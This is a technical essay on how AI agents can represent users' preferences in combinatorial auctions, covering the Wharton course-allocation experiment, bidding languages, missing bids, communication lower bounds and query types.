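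The new mechanism led by 44 students according to the reports but by 14 according to the students' own choices, and the statistical evidence for the smaller lead was fairly weak (a one-sided p-value of 0.094). The evidence on fairness was somewhat stronger, with 40 students envying fewer classmates under the new mechanism and 23 envying fewer under the old one. Budish and Kessler conclude that the students reported accurately enough for the new mechanism to beat the old auction, but that their mistakes meaningfully reduced its advantage. Wharton adopted the mechanism in 2013, with more training on how to set the values.

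Over two thirds of the apparent lead disappeared despite the 84.4% agreement rate, so the remaining 15.6% should not be read as the share of the benefit lost. The table also shows why judging an agent's results by the valuation it used to bid can be misleading. The computer bought each student the best affordable schedule according to the report, so wherever the report was wrong, the purchase was likely to be worth less to the student than the report indicated.

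### Users who make mistakes or have no settled valuation

All of this assumes that the students' choices show their true preferences, which they may not. The choices had no effect on the students' actual schedules, and some were probably careless. Budish and Kessler asked each student to compare the schedules from the two mechanisms twice, as the first question and the last, with the sides swapped. Of the 115 students who had two different schedules, 17 (15%) changed their answer, which is almost the same as the rate at which reports contradicted choices.

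This allows a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement comes from errors in the choices. If each answer has an independent 8% chance of being wrong, about 15% of students will give two different answers. At that error rate, the reports need to be wrong only about 9% of the time to produce contradictions in 15.6% of comparisons. The estimate assumes that this pair of schedules was about as hard to compare as the others. Some of the 17 may also have been indifferent, which the form didn't let them indicate. Even so, the estimate suggests that the reports were a good deal more accurate than the raw rate implies.

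A deeper objection is that users may have no settled preferences for their choices to reveal. A laboratory that has never bought priority may have no figure in mind until asked, and might give a different figure if the question were worded differently. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) describes a standard economic model in which the utility behind a choice has a systematic part and a random part. Repeated questioning would average out the random part. But according to the paper, the systematic part is itself subject to biases, such as loss aversion and framing effects, which repetition does not remove. An agent that learned a user's biased choices perfectly would get a perfect score for agreement and might still serve the user badly.

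Some users are also still learning what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person whose choices improve until their average loss from mistakes becomes negligible. In general, these choices show which option the person likes best in each situation, but not how the other options compare. An agent bidding for bundles needs to know how the others compare, because the favourite may cost too much.

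Inconsistent choices don't prove that a user has no settled preferences, though. Another group of Hakimov and Khanna's students picked one place from those still available when their turn came. They had a formula that determined which place was best and a calculator to apply it, but they still missed the best place about 16% of the time.

A test against a user's choices can be useful even if the user has no settled preferences. The user's consistency shows roughly how well an agent can do. If a user's answers are wrong 8% of the time, a perfect agent would agree with about 92% of them, and an agent that agrees with only 70% is missing something. If a user prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no valuation can match more than two of the three choices, and the agent should probably ask again before it bids much on any of them. Random errors in the choices tend to narrow the gap between a good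 agent and a bad one without reversing it, so a comparison between two agents is less sensitive but still fair. A shared bias is more dangerous because it could favour the agent that copies it.

The objection is strongest where value is a matter of taste. It is weaker for the laboratory's training job, which was done under a contract with a client. The laboratory could check the value an agent assigned to eight nodes against the job's finish date and the client's payment, even if nobody there could have priced them beforehand.

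### Why satisfaction ratings are weak evidence

A user usually sees only what the agent won and paid, and has little idea what a better agent would have achieved. The laboratory whose agent reported 50 knows that it lost, but it would have to learn the rival's bid and compare it with its own value for the full set to find out that it missed a surplus of 20. So although asking users whether they are happy with the result would be much simpler, their answers may not show how faithfully the agent represented them.

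When Budish and Kessler asked students to compare the two schedules directly, students tended to prefer the one from the new mechanism, but their satisfaction ratings did not show this preference. On a seven-point scale, they rated their courses at 4.67 under the new mechanism and 5.00 under the old auction, a difference that could easily be chance. Ratings can mix up the result with the process. Students felt that they understood the new mechanism less well and had less control over their schedules, which may have affected how they rated their courses. Ratings also failed to reveal weak AI agents in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), where users with a less capable agent got worse deals but rated them about as fair as other users rated theirs.

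## Choosing a format for stating preferences over bundles

Students in Budish and Kessler's experiment could not state a preference for three particular courses together, because the format allowed combinations of at most two. Other bidding languages can express more preferences but can require far longer statements. Nisan describes this in *Bidding and Allocation in Combinatorial Auctions* as a trade-off between expressiveness and simplicity, where a simple language is easy for people to use and for the auctioneer's computer to process.

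### Four basic languages

The shortest format lists one value for each item, and a bundle's value is the sum of its items' values. This format can express only additive valuations, in which no item affects the worth of another.

A user can also add an adjustment for each pair of items. Abraham, Babaioff and colleagues (2012), in *Combinatorial Auctions with Restricted Complements*, give a general formula for the value of a bundle S:

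v(S) = (sum of w_j over every item j in S) + (sum of w_e over every group e that lies wholly inside S).

Here w_j is the value of item j alone and w_e is the bonus for having all of group e. With groups of two, describing preferences over 20 items takes at most 210 numbers, compared with more than a million for the full valuation. Adding groups of three raises the maximum to 1,350. Abraham and colleagues allow only bonuses, which rules out substitutes, but they cite earlier work that also allows penalties.

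OR bids and XOR bids are both lists of bundles with prices. With an OR bid, the user is willing to win any number of the listed bundles, as long as they don't overlap, and to pay for each. With an XOR bid, the user can win at most one. Endriss (2009), in *Bidding Languages*, gives the rules for combining two valuations, v1 and v2:

(v1 OR v2)(S) = the highest v1(T) + v2(S without T), over every T inside S

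(v1 XOR v2)(S) = the higher of v1(S) and v2(S).

Nisan shows that OR bids can express every valuation without substitutes, and no others. XOR bids can express any valuation in which an extra item never makes a bundle worth less (free disposal).

The laboratory from the earlier example could state its preferences over compute (C), data (D) and priority (P) in any of the four languages.

| Language | The laboratory's statement | Implied value of the full set |
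| --- | --- | --- |
| Item values | C 40, D 10, P 0 | 50 |
| Item values with pairwise adjustments | The same, plus 40 for C with D and 20 for C with P | 110 |
| OR bid | C 40, D 10, CD 90, CP 60, CDP 120 | 120 |
| XOR bid | The same five entries | 120 |

Two of the seven bundles, P and DP, need no entry in the lists, because P is worth nothing alone and DP is worth the same as D, which is already listed.

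The pairwise version is missing the bonus of 10 that appears only with all three items, because an adjustment for C with P can't depend on whether D is there too. No set of item values and pair adjustments would get all seven bundles right. In *Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation*, Lahaie and Parkes (2004) note that every valuation can be written in exactly one way as a sum of terms for items, pairs and larger sets, and the laboratory's includes a term of 10 for all three items.

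OR and XOR give the same values here because the laboratory's items are not substitutes. In the training example, the two blocks of eight nodes were substitutes, since both together were worth 100, the same as either one alone. If an agent joined the bids for those blocks with OR, it would commit the laboratory to paying up to 200 for two blocks worth 100 together.

### How long the statement gets

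A valuation that takes one line in one language may take a million in another. The table shows how many entries each language needs for three simple valuations of 20 items. The language in the last column allows adjustments for groups of any size.

| Valuation | Items and pairs | OR | XOR | Items and all groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every item is worth 1, however many the user has | 20 | 20 | 1,048,575 | 20 |
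| One item is worth 1 and further items add nothing | Impossible | Impossible | 20 | 1,048,575 |
| Any 11 items are worth 1 and fewer are worth nothing | Impossible | 167,960 | 167,960 | 431,910 |

XOR does badly on the additive valuation because every bundle is worth more than any smaller bundle it contains, so each needs its own entry. Adjustments do badly when the bidder needs only one item. Suppose the laboratory needs one block of nodes and would pay 100 for any of three. A penalty of 100 for each pair gives the right value for two blocks but values all three at 300 − 300 = 0 instead of 100. A three-way bonus of 100 corrects this, but a fourth block would then require a four-way adjustment, and so on. A tool limited to pairwise adjustments can therefore badly undervalue a large bundle of substitutes, and it can also miss bonuses that require three or more complements.

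Combining OR and XOR helps with some of these cases. Suppose a job can run in either of two data centres with ten servers each, but can't be split between them, and each server in the chosen centre is worth 1. An agent can express this with 20 bids by joining the ten bids in each centre with OR and putting XOR between the centres. If the language only allows XOR inside groups and OR between them, the agent needs about 2,000 bids, by a theorem of Nisan's. The order doesn't matter in a language that lets bidders invent "phantom" items. A bidder that wants only one of two bundles adds the same phantom item to both bids, and since there is only one of that item, only one bid can win. Nisan proves that this language can express any combination of ORs and XORs without using more bids.

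Even phantom items don't shorten a bid for "any 11 of 20" items, because every set of 11 still needs its own entry. A market for interchangeable goods should let users state a quantity, as Mirage did when it accepted bids for any 64 sensors.

The most compact bidding language would accept a computer program as a bid. The formula that valued the laboratory's nodes by their finish date would be a very short program. Nisan sees no hope of an auctioneer finding a reasonable allocation among such bids, but an agent can keep the formula private and use it to calculate bids in whatever language the market accepts. The user can therefore state preferences to the agent in a different format from the one the agent uses with the market.

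Users may also want to check what their agent has offered. With an XOR bid, they can find the offer for a bundle by looking for the highest price listed for that bundle or any part of it. With a long OR bid, working out the offer for a single bundle can be as hard as the auctioneer's allocation problem, because the user has to find the way of splitting the bundle among the listed bids that gives the highest total.

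### When a bundle is missing from the list

XOR bids are standard in package auctions for spectrum, where nobody can list everything. Canada has put more than 100 licences up for sale at once and capped each bidder at 2,000 bids. That is enough to cover every bundle of ten items, but not of eleven. Bichler, Milgrom and Schwarz, in *Taming the Communication and Computation Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions*, discuss the resulting "missing bids problem". (Bidders often list far fewer bundles than the rules allow.)

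Under the usual XOR rule, an unlisted bundle is valued at no more than the best listed bundle inside it. Suppose the laboratory's agent never asks about the full set and lists only C, D, CD and CP. The full set is then valued at 90, the same as CD. The agent has in effect reported that priority adds nothing once the laboratory has compute and data, when it adds 30. Against the hospital and the archive, the laboratory therefore loses the priority slot and 5 of its surplus, as it did with the low bid in the first example.

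Leaving out a smaller bundle can be just as costly. If the hospital still values C at 70 but the archive values P at 35, the laboratory does best by winning C and D for 70, with a surplus of 20. An agent that listed only the full set would win all three items for 105, with a surplus of 15.

Some auctions are stricter about unlisted bundles. In *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (2025), bidders can win only bundles they listed, and Bichler and colleagues' version of XOR assigns a bid of zero to all others. These rules make little difference if the auctioneer can leave items unsold, since it can give the laboratory C and D and keep P. The main loss is that the auctioneer doesn't know the laboratory would pay more for all three.

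Bichler and colleagues analyse a language that lets bidders price packages they haven't listed. The bidder names a base package and a price, then a markup or discount for having more or less of each product. In one of their examples, a bidder offers 200 for a base package of two licences in each of two areas. Having four licences in the first area instead of two adds 170, so the bid for that package is 370, with no separate entry needed. In an American sale with 14 licences in each of 406 areas, a bidder could price every possible package with 5,685 numbers.

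The laboratory could start from the full set, valued at 120, and subtract 30 for losing P, 60 for losing D and 110 for losing C. These four numbers give the right value for the full set and all three pairs, but they value C alone at 30 instead of 40, and D alone at −20. This is still additive pricing, but because it starts from the bundle the laboratory hopes to win, the errors fall on bundles it is less likely to win.

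In simulations with seven bids per bidder, Bichler and colleagues found that XOR bids produced 5.5% less total value than this base-package language. But they had generated the bidders' valuations from base packages and adjustments, which was bound to favour that format. When they started from XOR valuations instead, the base-package language lost about 4% of the value with ten packages per bidder and 2% with 25. Better evidence comes from Canada's 2014 auction, where a linear formula fitted most bidders' package bids almost perfectly. However, these were bids rather than valuations, and some bidders may have used a linear formula to produce them.

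An agent can also fill the gaps with its own estimates. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025), a language model estimates the value of every bundle the user hasn't priced. The agent cuts each estimate by a quarter and adds the reduced figure to the XOR bid if it is still higher than the value the existing list implies. The table shows the effect on the laboratory if its agent had left out the full set and one rival wanted only that set. The winner pays the losing bid.

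| How the agent fills the gap | Reported value | Surplus, rival at 100 | Surplus, rival at 130 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves it empty | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimates 110 | 110 | 20 | 0 |
| Estimates 110, less a quarter | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimates 150 | 150 | 20 | −10 |
| Estimates 150, less a quarter | 112.5 | 20 | 0 |

The cut prevents a loss when the estimate is too high, but it makes a good estimate useless, since a quarter off 110 leaves 82.5, which is below the 90 that the list already implies. Huang and colleagues have good reason to be cautious, because their auction prices each bundle at the value the agent reported, so an overestimate can raise what the user pays. The case for a cut is weaker under VCG payments, because average regret in the earlier calculation depended only on the size of an error, not its direction. A cut would then make sense only if the agent's estimates tended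 to be too high, or if the user minded losing money more than missing a bargain.

The choice also affects who notices a mistake. A user who misses a purchase because the agent left a gap will probably never know. If the agent instead fills the gap with too high a value, the user may have to pay more than the goods are worth because of a bid they never saw, and a rival may lose the goods or pay more for them. An agent that fills gaps should therefore tell the user which values are its own estimates, at least for the bundles it might win.

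### Preferences in plain words

A sentence of free text can express what would take many entries in a bidding language. Soumalias and colleagues give the example of a student who wants classes close together to free up a day, prefers laboratory sections in the morning, and needs at least one of courses D and E but not both. The student can state the laboratory preference once, without listing every course that has a laboratory section. If a schedule with neither D nor E were worth nothing, Wharton's pairwise tool could not express that requirement, because every other course would have value only alongside D or E, and representing this takes terms that involve three courses at once.

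The drawback is that many valuations fit the same words. Suppose the laboratory writes that data is worth much more with compute, and that priority is useless without compute. That description fits its true valuation, but it would also fit a value of 110 or 150 for the full set. Adding that priority matters more once the laboratory has the data would rule out 110 and express the three-way bonus that the pairwise format missed, but 150 would still be possible. Similarly, "not both" could mean a strict ban or a mild dislike.

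Logical bids avoid this ambiguity because each has only one meaning. In *Bidding Languages for Combinatorial Auctions*, Boutilier and Hoos propose a language in which bids are logical formulas, so a user could ask for compute and either of two datasets in a single bid. However, the user has to know what to write and has to name a price.

Huang and colleagues found that a model from OpenAI and one from Google gave broadly consistent values when they read the same descriptions of simulated bidders. But those descriptions already contained dollar values for some bundles and a procedure for valuing the rest, which most users would not think to write. Two models can also agree on a reading that the user would reject. Soumalias and colleagues need less information from a student's text. They have a language model use it to choose between pairs of schedules, and treat the choices as noisy evidence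 about the student's values. The accuracy of such readings is a separate question from what the words can express.

Free text also makes strategic misreporting harder to analyse. Huang and colleagues point out that it is hard even to define a profitable misreport in ordinary language, which may leave users less inclined to attempt one.

### A rule for choosing

A designer should choose a format according to how the values of the user's items combine. XOR suits a user who wants one of a few alternatives, such as the same job in any of three data centres. Item values with adjustments suit a user who wants many items whose values mostly add up, with a three-way term wherever a third item changes what a pair is worth. A base package with markups and discounts suits a user who has one main plan and would accept small changes to it, because it is shorter and is most accurate for bundles close to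 that plan. For interchangeable goods, the user should be able to state a quantity.

When a user can explain what the items are for but can't price them, the agent should accept that explanation in words, ask for a few values to fix the scale, and calculate the bids. It should then show the user the value those bids imply for the largest bundle it might win. In the laboratory's case, this check would have shown that the pairwise format undervalued that bundle by 10.

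## How much must be communicated in the worst case

A format can shorten a user's statement of values only if those values follow a pattern. Nisan and Segal (2006) proved in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that an auctioneer cannot, in general, avoid lengthy communication by asking only about the bundles that might win. Any procedure that always finds an efficient allocation also reveals prices that support it. If valuations can take any form, the communication needed for those prices alone grows exponentially with the number of items.

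Prices support an allocation if every bidder likes its own bundle at least as well as any other at those prices, and the seller could not earn more by dividing the items differently. Bidders may face different prices, and a bundle's price can differ from the sum of its items' prices.

### Why finding the best allocation reveals prices

*Communication in Economic Mechanisms* (Segal, 2006) gives a small example. Two honest bidders want one item, and each values it at 0, 1, 2 or 3. Reporting both values takes four bits, where a bit is one yes-or-no answer, but two bits are enough to give the item to a bidder who values it most. The first bidder says whether its value is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3). The second then takes the item or leaves it to the first. After "low" it takes the item unless its own value is 0, and after "high" it takes the item only if its own value is 3.

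Nobody mentions a price, yet each of the four possible conversations determines one:

| First bidder | Second bidder | What a listener learns | Supporting price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Gives it up | First has 0 or 1, second has 0 | 0 |
| Low | Takes it | First has 0 or 1, second has at least 1 | 1 |
| High | Gives it up | First has 2 or 3, second has at most 2 | 2 |
| High | Takes it | First has 2 or 3, second has 3 | 3 |

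When both bidders have the same value, only a price equal to that value supports the outcome. There are four such cases, each with a different price, so any procedure needs at least four different conversations and therefore at least two bits of communication.

The general argument is similar. At the end of a conversation, a listener can work out which valuations each bidder might have. For each bidder and each bundle, let the price be the most that the bidder could gain, under any of those valuations, by switching to that bundle from the assigned one. At these prices, no bidder wants to switch. If the seller could earn more from another allocation, some combination of the possible valuations would make that allocation more valuable than the chosen one, so the procedure would have chosen the wrong allocation for those valuations.

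This argument holds even if nobody has an incentive to lie. Segal assumes that bidders follow the procedure and remarks that they might as well be computers running their programs. Replacing selfish people with perfectly cooperative AI agents would therefore not change the bound.

### A proof for two bidders

Let the number of items, n, be even, and suppose that every bundle is worth either 0 or 1. Bundles with fewer than half the items are worth 0, and those with more than half are worth 1. A bundle with exactly half the items may be worth 0 or 1, whatever the other half-size bundles are worth. If there are H half-size bundles, there are 2^H possible valuations. Each valuation v has a partner, its dual:

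v*(S) = 1 − v(complement of S),

where the complement of S is every item outside S. The proof has four steps.

1. Suppose the first bidder has the valuation v and the second has v*. If the first gets S and the second gets the rest, the total value is v(S) + 1 − v(S) = 1. Every division of the items is equally good.
2. Suppose a different pair, w and w*, leads to the same conversation as v and v*. Each bidder's messages depend only on its own valuation and on what both have said so far. The conversation would therefore also be the same if the first bidder had v and the second had w*, or if the first had w and the second had v*. All four pairs end with the same allocation, in which the first bidder gets some bundle A and the second gets the rest.
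3. The valuations v and w must differ on some half-size bundle T. Say that v(T) = 1 and w(T) = 0. With v and w*, giving T to the first bidder and the rest to the second is worth 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. An efficient procedure must reach 2 as well, so v(A) = 1 and w(A) = 0.
4. With w and v*, the same allocation is worth w(A) + 1 − v(A) = 0. Giving everything to either bidder would have been worth 1, so the procedure has failed.

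Therefore, no two of the 2^H pairs can share a conversation. Because k bits allow at most 2^k different conversations, the longest one must have at least H bits.

The argument is easy to see with two items, compute and data. Let v be the valuation of a bidder who wants only compute, and w the valuation of a bidder who wants only data. Each is its own dual. If the conversation were the same when both bidders want compute as when both want data, it would also be the same when the first wants compute and the second wants data, and when their wishes are reversed. No single allocation is right in both of the last two cases.

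Nisan and Segal state the bound as the binomial coefficient C(n, n/2), the number of bundles containing half the items. The total for both bidders is 252 bits for 10 items, 184,756 for 20 and 155,117,520 for 30, and it nearly doubles with each extra item. For 40 items, Nisan and Segal calculate that an average typist would need 164 years to type the bits.

If values can be any number instead of just 0 or 1, a procedure that guarantees an efficient allocation of n items must convey at least 2^n − 1 numbers, as many as one bidder's full valuation contains. Two bidders can meet this bound if one reports its full valuation and the other picks the best division, so in the worst case no series of questions requires less communication than full disclosure by one side.

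### Settling for less than the best

An auctioneer might accept a somewhat worse allocation if it required less communication. Selling all the items as one lot to the bidder who values the lot most requires very little. No bidder's share in the best division can be worth more to that bidder than the whole lot is worth to the winner, so with N bidders the sale achieves at least 1/N of the highest possible total value, or at least half with two bidders.

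The proof's lower bound also applies to guaranteeing more than half of the best total. In the third step, the best total was 2, so any whole-number total above half of it also had to be 2. With two bidders and 20 items, guaranteeing even 51% of the best total therefore takes at least 184,756 bits.

For more bidders, Nisan and Segal use a different construction. They take a large collection of ways to split the items into N parts, chosen so that a part from one split always overlaps with every part from any other. Each bidder has a list of splits and wants its own part from any one of them. All N bidders can win if one split is on every list, but only one can win if no split is on two lists. To beat the one-lot sale, a procedure must distinguish these two cases, which means finding out whether exponentially long lists share an entry. The bound is weak in small markets. For three bidders, the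 formula gives only about 20 bits with 100 items, but more than a million with 300.

With many bidders, another simple procedure does better than the one-lot sale. In each round, every remaining bidder names the bundle of unsold items with the highest ratio of value to the square root of its size. The bidder with the highest ratio wins that bundle and leaves. With n items, this guarantees 1/√n of the maximum total value, or 22% with 20 items and 10% with 100. Doing substantially better takes exponential communication, according to *Combinatorial Auctions Do Need Modest Interaction* (Assadi, 2017).

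Restricting the valuations improves the guarantees. The table shows what honest bidders can achieve with polynomial communication, meaning that the number of bits grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of items. Most of the figures come from a summary in *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders* (Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang, 2025).

| Valuations | Meaning | Guaranteed share of the best total |
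| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrestricted | An extra item never makes a bundle worth less | About 1/√n |
| Subadditive | Two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their values | 50% |
| XOS | The user will pursue one of several projects, and each project puts a fixed value on every item | 63% |
| Submodular | An item adds less, the more the user already has | Somewhere between 63% and 82% |
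| Gross substitutes | Raising one item's price never makes the user drop another item | 100% |

Each row is a special case of the row above it. The laboratory from the earlier examples fits only the first row, because its compute and data are complements. A market for packages of compute, data and priority would therefore attract the kind of bidder for whom the guarantees are weakest.

Full efficiency can require a lot of communication even when bidders have submodular valuations. Suppose two such bidders are competing for 20 items. If the auctioneer offers the items one at a time and gives each to the bidder who gains more from it, the bidders report only 40 numbers, and the allocation is guaranteed at least half the maximum total value. Nisan and Segal prove that guaranteeing more than 97.5% of the maximum takes at least 184,755 bits.

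Identical items require much less communication. Suppose two bidders each value a full set of 1,000 identical servers at 100. Each can report how many servers it needs to reach a value of 5, of 10, and so on up to 100. Each report contains 20 numbers of 10 bits, so the two reports take 400 bits. They understate each bidder's value for any number of servers by less than 5, so an auctioneer who uses them can find an allocation whose total value is at most 10 below the highest possible, which is at least 100. Guaranteeing the highest possible value would again require communicating as many numbers as one bidder's full valuation contains, which here is 1,000.

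The worst case might be rare. Nisan and Segal show that for some probability distributions over valuations, beating the one-lot sale even on average takes exponential communication, but they do not claim that those distributions are realistic. Their construction allows bidders' valuations to be correlated. For two bidders with independent valuations, they prove the weaker result that, for some distributions, achieving 99.5% efficiency on average takes exponential communication.

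Knowing the distribution of valuations can also help a great deal. *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples* (Rubinstein and Singla, 2026) studies buyers with independent XOS valuations who arrive one at a time. The seller uses a sample of earlier valuations to price the items so that each sells about half the time. Each arriving buyer then answers one question, naming the best bundle of remaining items at those prices. On average, this achieves nearly half the best possible total value, and no rule can guarantee more than half when buyers arrive one at a time, even for a single item. The number of samples needed grows so slowly that going from 1,000 items to a million adds only a constant. However, each sample consists of a valuation for every buyer, the seller must be able to query these valuations freely, and XOS valuations exclude complements.

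### When simple bidders make the problem harder

The hospital in the earlier example wanted only compute, so it could state its whole valuation in one line. Qiu and colleagues prove that bidders this simple can still make the problem harder. When many bidders who each want one particular bundle join a market of subadditive bidders, the share that polynomial communication can guarantee falls from a half to a third. When they join XOS bidders, it falls from 63% to a half.

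In one worst-case construction for XOS bidders, the items form a grid with a row for each XOS bidder and a column for each simple bidder. A simple bidder wants its entire column. An XOS bidder is satisfied with the items in its row from any one of a huge number of small sets of columns. If all the XOS bidders can use the same few columns, nearly all the simple bidders can get their columns too. But to find those few columns, the auctioneer has to compare the XOS bidders' exponentially long lists of acceptable sets.

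The full drop occurs only as the number of complex bidders grows. With two subadditive bidders, the guarantee stays at a half no matter how many simple bidders join. Still, the auctioneer's task may be hard even when a user's own preferences are simple.

### The cost of making honesty safe

All these figures assume that bidders tell the truth. If a procedure finds an exactly efficient allocation, giving bidders a reason to be honest requires relatively little extra communication. The auctioneer can calculate VCG payments by repeating the procedure without each bidder in turn, which multiplies the communication by at most N + 1. *On the Communication Requirements of Verifying the VCG Outcome* (Lahaie and Parkes, 2008) shows that some settings, such as the sale of a single item, need no extra communication. When there are several units of each good, the extra communication can approach the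 amount needed for those repetitions.

If the auctioneer only approximates the optimal allocation, a bidder facing VCG payments may gain by misreporting its values to steer the auctioneer to a better one.

For unrestricted valuations, the best known deterministic rules that make honesty optimal for bidders guarantee only about (log n)/n of the highest possible total value, where n is the number of items. With 1,000 items, that is about 1%, ignoring constant factors, compared with 3% if bidders are assumed to be honest. For subadditive, XOS and submodular valuations, the guarantee is about √((log n)/n), or 10% with 1,000 items, compared with at least 50% if bidders are assumed to be honest.

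Some of this gap is unavoidable, though nobody knows how much. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (Ron, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) proves this for three bidders, each of whom either has a subadditive valuation or wants one particular bundle. Any deterministic truthful rule that guarantees 36.6% of the best possible total value takes exponential communication, while honest bidders can reach 50% with polynomial communication.

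Truthfulness requires far more communication if honesty must be a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best for a bidder whatever the others do. The results so far require honesty to be best only when the others behave consistently with some valuation. The two definitions are equivalent if everyone submits one sealed report, but in an auction with several rounds, a rival can plan to be accommodating after one message and hostile after another. A bidder whose honest message would provoke the hostile response may then do better by sending the other one. To prevent this, the auctioneer has to limit how later rounds depend on earlier answers, but that dependence is what allows an auction with several rounds to use less communication than full reports.

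*The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (Qiu, 2026) measures how much of the maximum welfare deterministic dominant-strategy rules can guarantee if they never pay bidders or charge them more than their bundles are worth. With unrestricted valuations, the best share that a rule using 2^γ bits can guarantee is proportional to γ/n. Even for gross substitutes, where honest bidders can reach full efficiency with polynomial communication, the share that such a rule can guarantee shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows. Qiu notes that there is still no comparable bound for ordinary truthful rules with unrestricted valuations.

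Randomness avoids much of this problem. For XOS bidders, Rubinstein and Singla give a randomised rule that needs no prior information, makes honesty a dominant strategy whatever the random draws, and guarantees a share proportional to 1/(log log n). That share falls so slowly that it changes little between 1,000 items and a million.

### What the bounds mean for an agent

The theorem is about dividing items well among several bidders. A single user has a much easier task once the prices are known. Under any truthful rule, as Dobzinski (2018), in *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation*, explains, a bidder in effect faces a menu with a price for each bundle and gets the best bundle on it. The menu depends only on the other bidders' valuations. If the laboratory could see its menu, it would only have to name its favourite bundle. With 20 items, that takes 20 bits, one for each item,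 instead of 184,756. (The laboratory might still have to think hard about which bundle is best, and counting bits leaves out that effort.)

An agent is more useful if it can act without its user, but then the user has to brief it before anyone knows the prices. Take the 0-or-1 valuations from the proof, and suppose two users disagree only about the half-size bundle T. If T costs one half and every other bundle is too expensive to buy, one user should buy T and the other should not, so they need different briefings. To bid perfectly at any prices, an agent therefore needs a briefing that distinguishes all 2^H valuations. This takes at least H bits, the same number as in the theorem, but here they must all come from one user.

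This leads to an argument that faster agents cannot solve the problem:

- If valuations are unrestricted, bidding perfectly at any prices requires exponentially many bits of information about the user's values.
- An agent can send information to the market very quickly, but it has to get the information about its user's values from the user.
- People convey information slowly.
- An agent that already knows something about its user needs fewer bits, but only to the extent that the user's values follow a pattern and the agent has the pattern right.

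*The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a survey by Zheng and Meister, found that people typing, moving, perceiving or remembering convey about 10 bits a second that affect the outcome of the task, as reported in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026). The table compares this rate with that of an agent whose connection carries a billion bits a second, 100 million times as many.

| Items | Bits | User | Agent |
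| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 252 | 25 seconds | Under a microsecond |
| 20 | 184,756 | 5 hours | 0.2 milliseconds |
| 30 | 155,117,520 | 6 months | 0.2 seconds |
| 40 | 137,846,528,820 | 437 years | 2.3 minutes |

The agent is 100 million times faster than the user, but the number of bits nearly doubles with each item, so the agent can handle only about 27 more items in the same time. The user's column probably assumes too fast a rate. The Wharton students in Budish and Kessler's experiment had ten minutes to value up to 25 courses. Twenty-five numbers from 1 to 100 and one pair adjustment come to fewer than 200 bits, or about a third of a bit per second. At that rate, 184,756 bits would take more than six days.

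Speed does help in auctions with many rounds. Assadi shows that, for subadditive bidders, a single round of polynomial-length messages cannot come close to an efficient allocation, and that the number of rounds must grow with the market, roughly as log n/log log n. An agent that knows its user's values can take part in every round while the user does something else.

Users can also give an agent documents, which it reads much faster than a person can talk. A project plan may contain millions of bits, but few of them concern the value of bundles. Documents help most when they contain facts such as the payment and deadline in the laboratory's contract.

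The strongest objection to the argument is that nobody has the preferences it assumes. A user would need 184,756 independent opinions about bundles of ten items. Real opinions are usually connected by underlying reasons, which can make them much shorter to communicate. In the training example, the laboratory had to supply only three numbers, or about 30 bits. In general, if an agent knows that its user has one of K possible valuations, log₂ K bits are enough to identify which.

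The agent may be sure of the wrong pattern. For 20 items, the 210 item values and pair adjustments take about 1,470 bits at seven bits each. A user could convey them in two and a half minutes at 10 bits a second, or in a little over an hour at the students' pace. But they would not reveal a three-item bonus like the laboratory's.

Nisan and Segal warn against concluding that combinatorial auctions are useless. They say that anyone who proposes an auction should specify which preferences it works well for. Developers of bidding agents should do the same. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) has a similar result for agents that must agree on their objectives. The communication they need grows at least in proportion to the number of distinct tasks, so exponentially many tasks require exponential communication.

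More optimistic work on AI agents is compatible with these bounds. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak et al., 2025) argues that agents make preferences easier to elicit and so make more market designs feasible. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, language-model agents reduced the communication an auction needed. But each simulated bidder was based on a short written description. A description of 1,000 characters contains at most about 8,000 bits, far too few to specify an unrestricted valuation of 20 items. The experiments therefore show that agents can exploit structure in preferences, which is encouraging if real users' preferences have as much structure.

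The kind of question also matters. A demand query asks which bundle is best at given prices. *On the Computational Power of Iterative Auctions I* (Blumrosen and Nisan, 2005) shows that a polynomial number of demand queries can guarantee as good an approximation as polynomial communication generally allows. But *Exponential communication inefficiency of demand queries* constructs a special class of valuations for which full efficiency takes only a number of bits proportional to the number of items, while any procedure limited to demand queries needs exponentially many of them to do better than giving everything to one bidder. An agent that recognises such a class and can ask about it directly could ask its user far fewer questions.

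An agent may also guess the rest of a valuation correctly without asking. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but it limits how far anyone can check the guess. Nisan and Segal prove their bound even for an all-knowing adviser who only needs to convince others that an allocation is the best. With unrestricted valuations, a user who wanted to be certain the guess was right would have to check the agent's value for every half-size bundle.

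## Choosing which questions to ask

An agent can't check its guess about every bundle, but most bundles have no chance of winning, so it needs to use its limited questions on the ones that might.

### Value, demand and comparison questions

Auction researchers call these questions queries. A value query asks what a bundle is worth, a demand query asks which bundle is best at given prices, and a comparison query asks which of two bundles is better. Suppose an agent has asked the laboratory about compute (C), data (D) and priority (P) singly and in pairs, and estimates the full set at 110 instead of 120. Any of these questions would expose the error:

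| Question | Answer | What the agent learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is the full set worth? | 120 | The exact value of one bundle |
| What would you buy if C cost 50, D cost 25 and P cost 25? | The full set | It is worth at least 100, and beats CD and CP by at least 25, C and DP by at least 50, and D and P by at least 75 |
| Would you rather have the full set for 100 or CD for 75? | The full set | P adds at least 25 to CD |

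An estimate of 110 would mean that priority adds only 20 to compute and data, so all three answers rule it out. The demand query gives seven inequalities but no exact value, and the comparison gives only one inequality. The comparison would have been useless without prices, because the laboratory always values the full set at least as much as any part of it.

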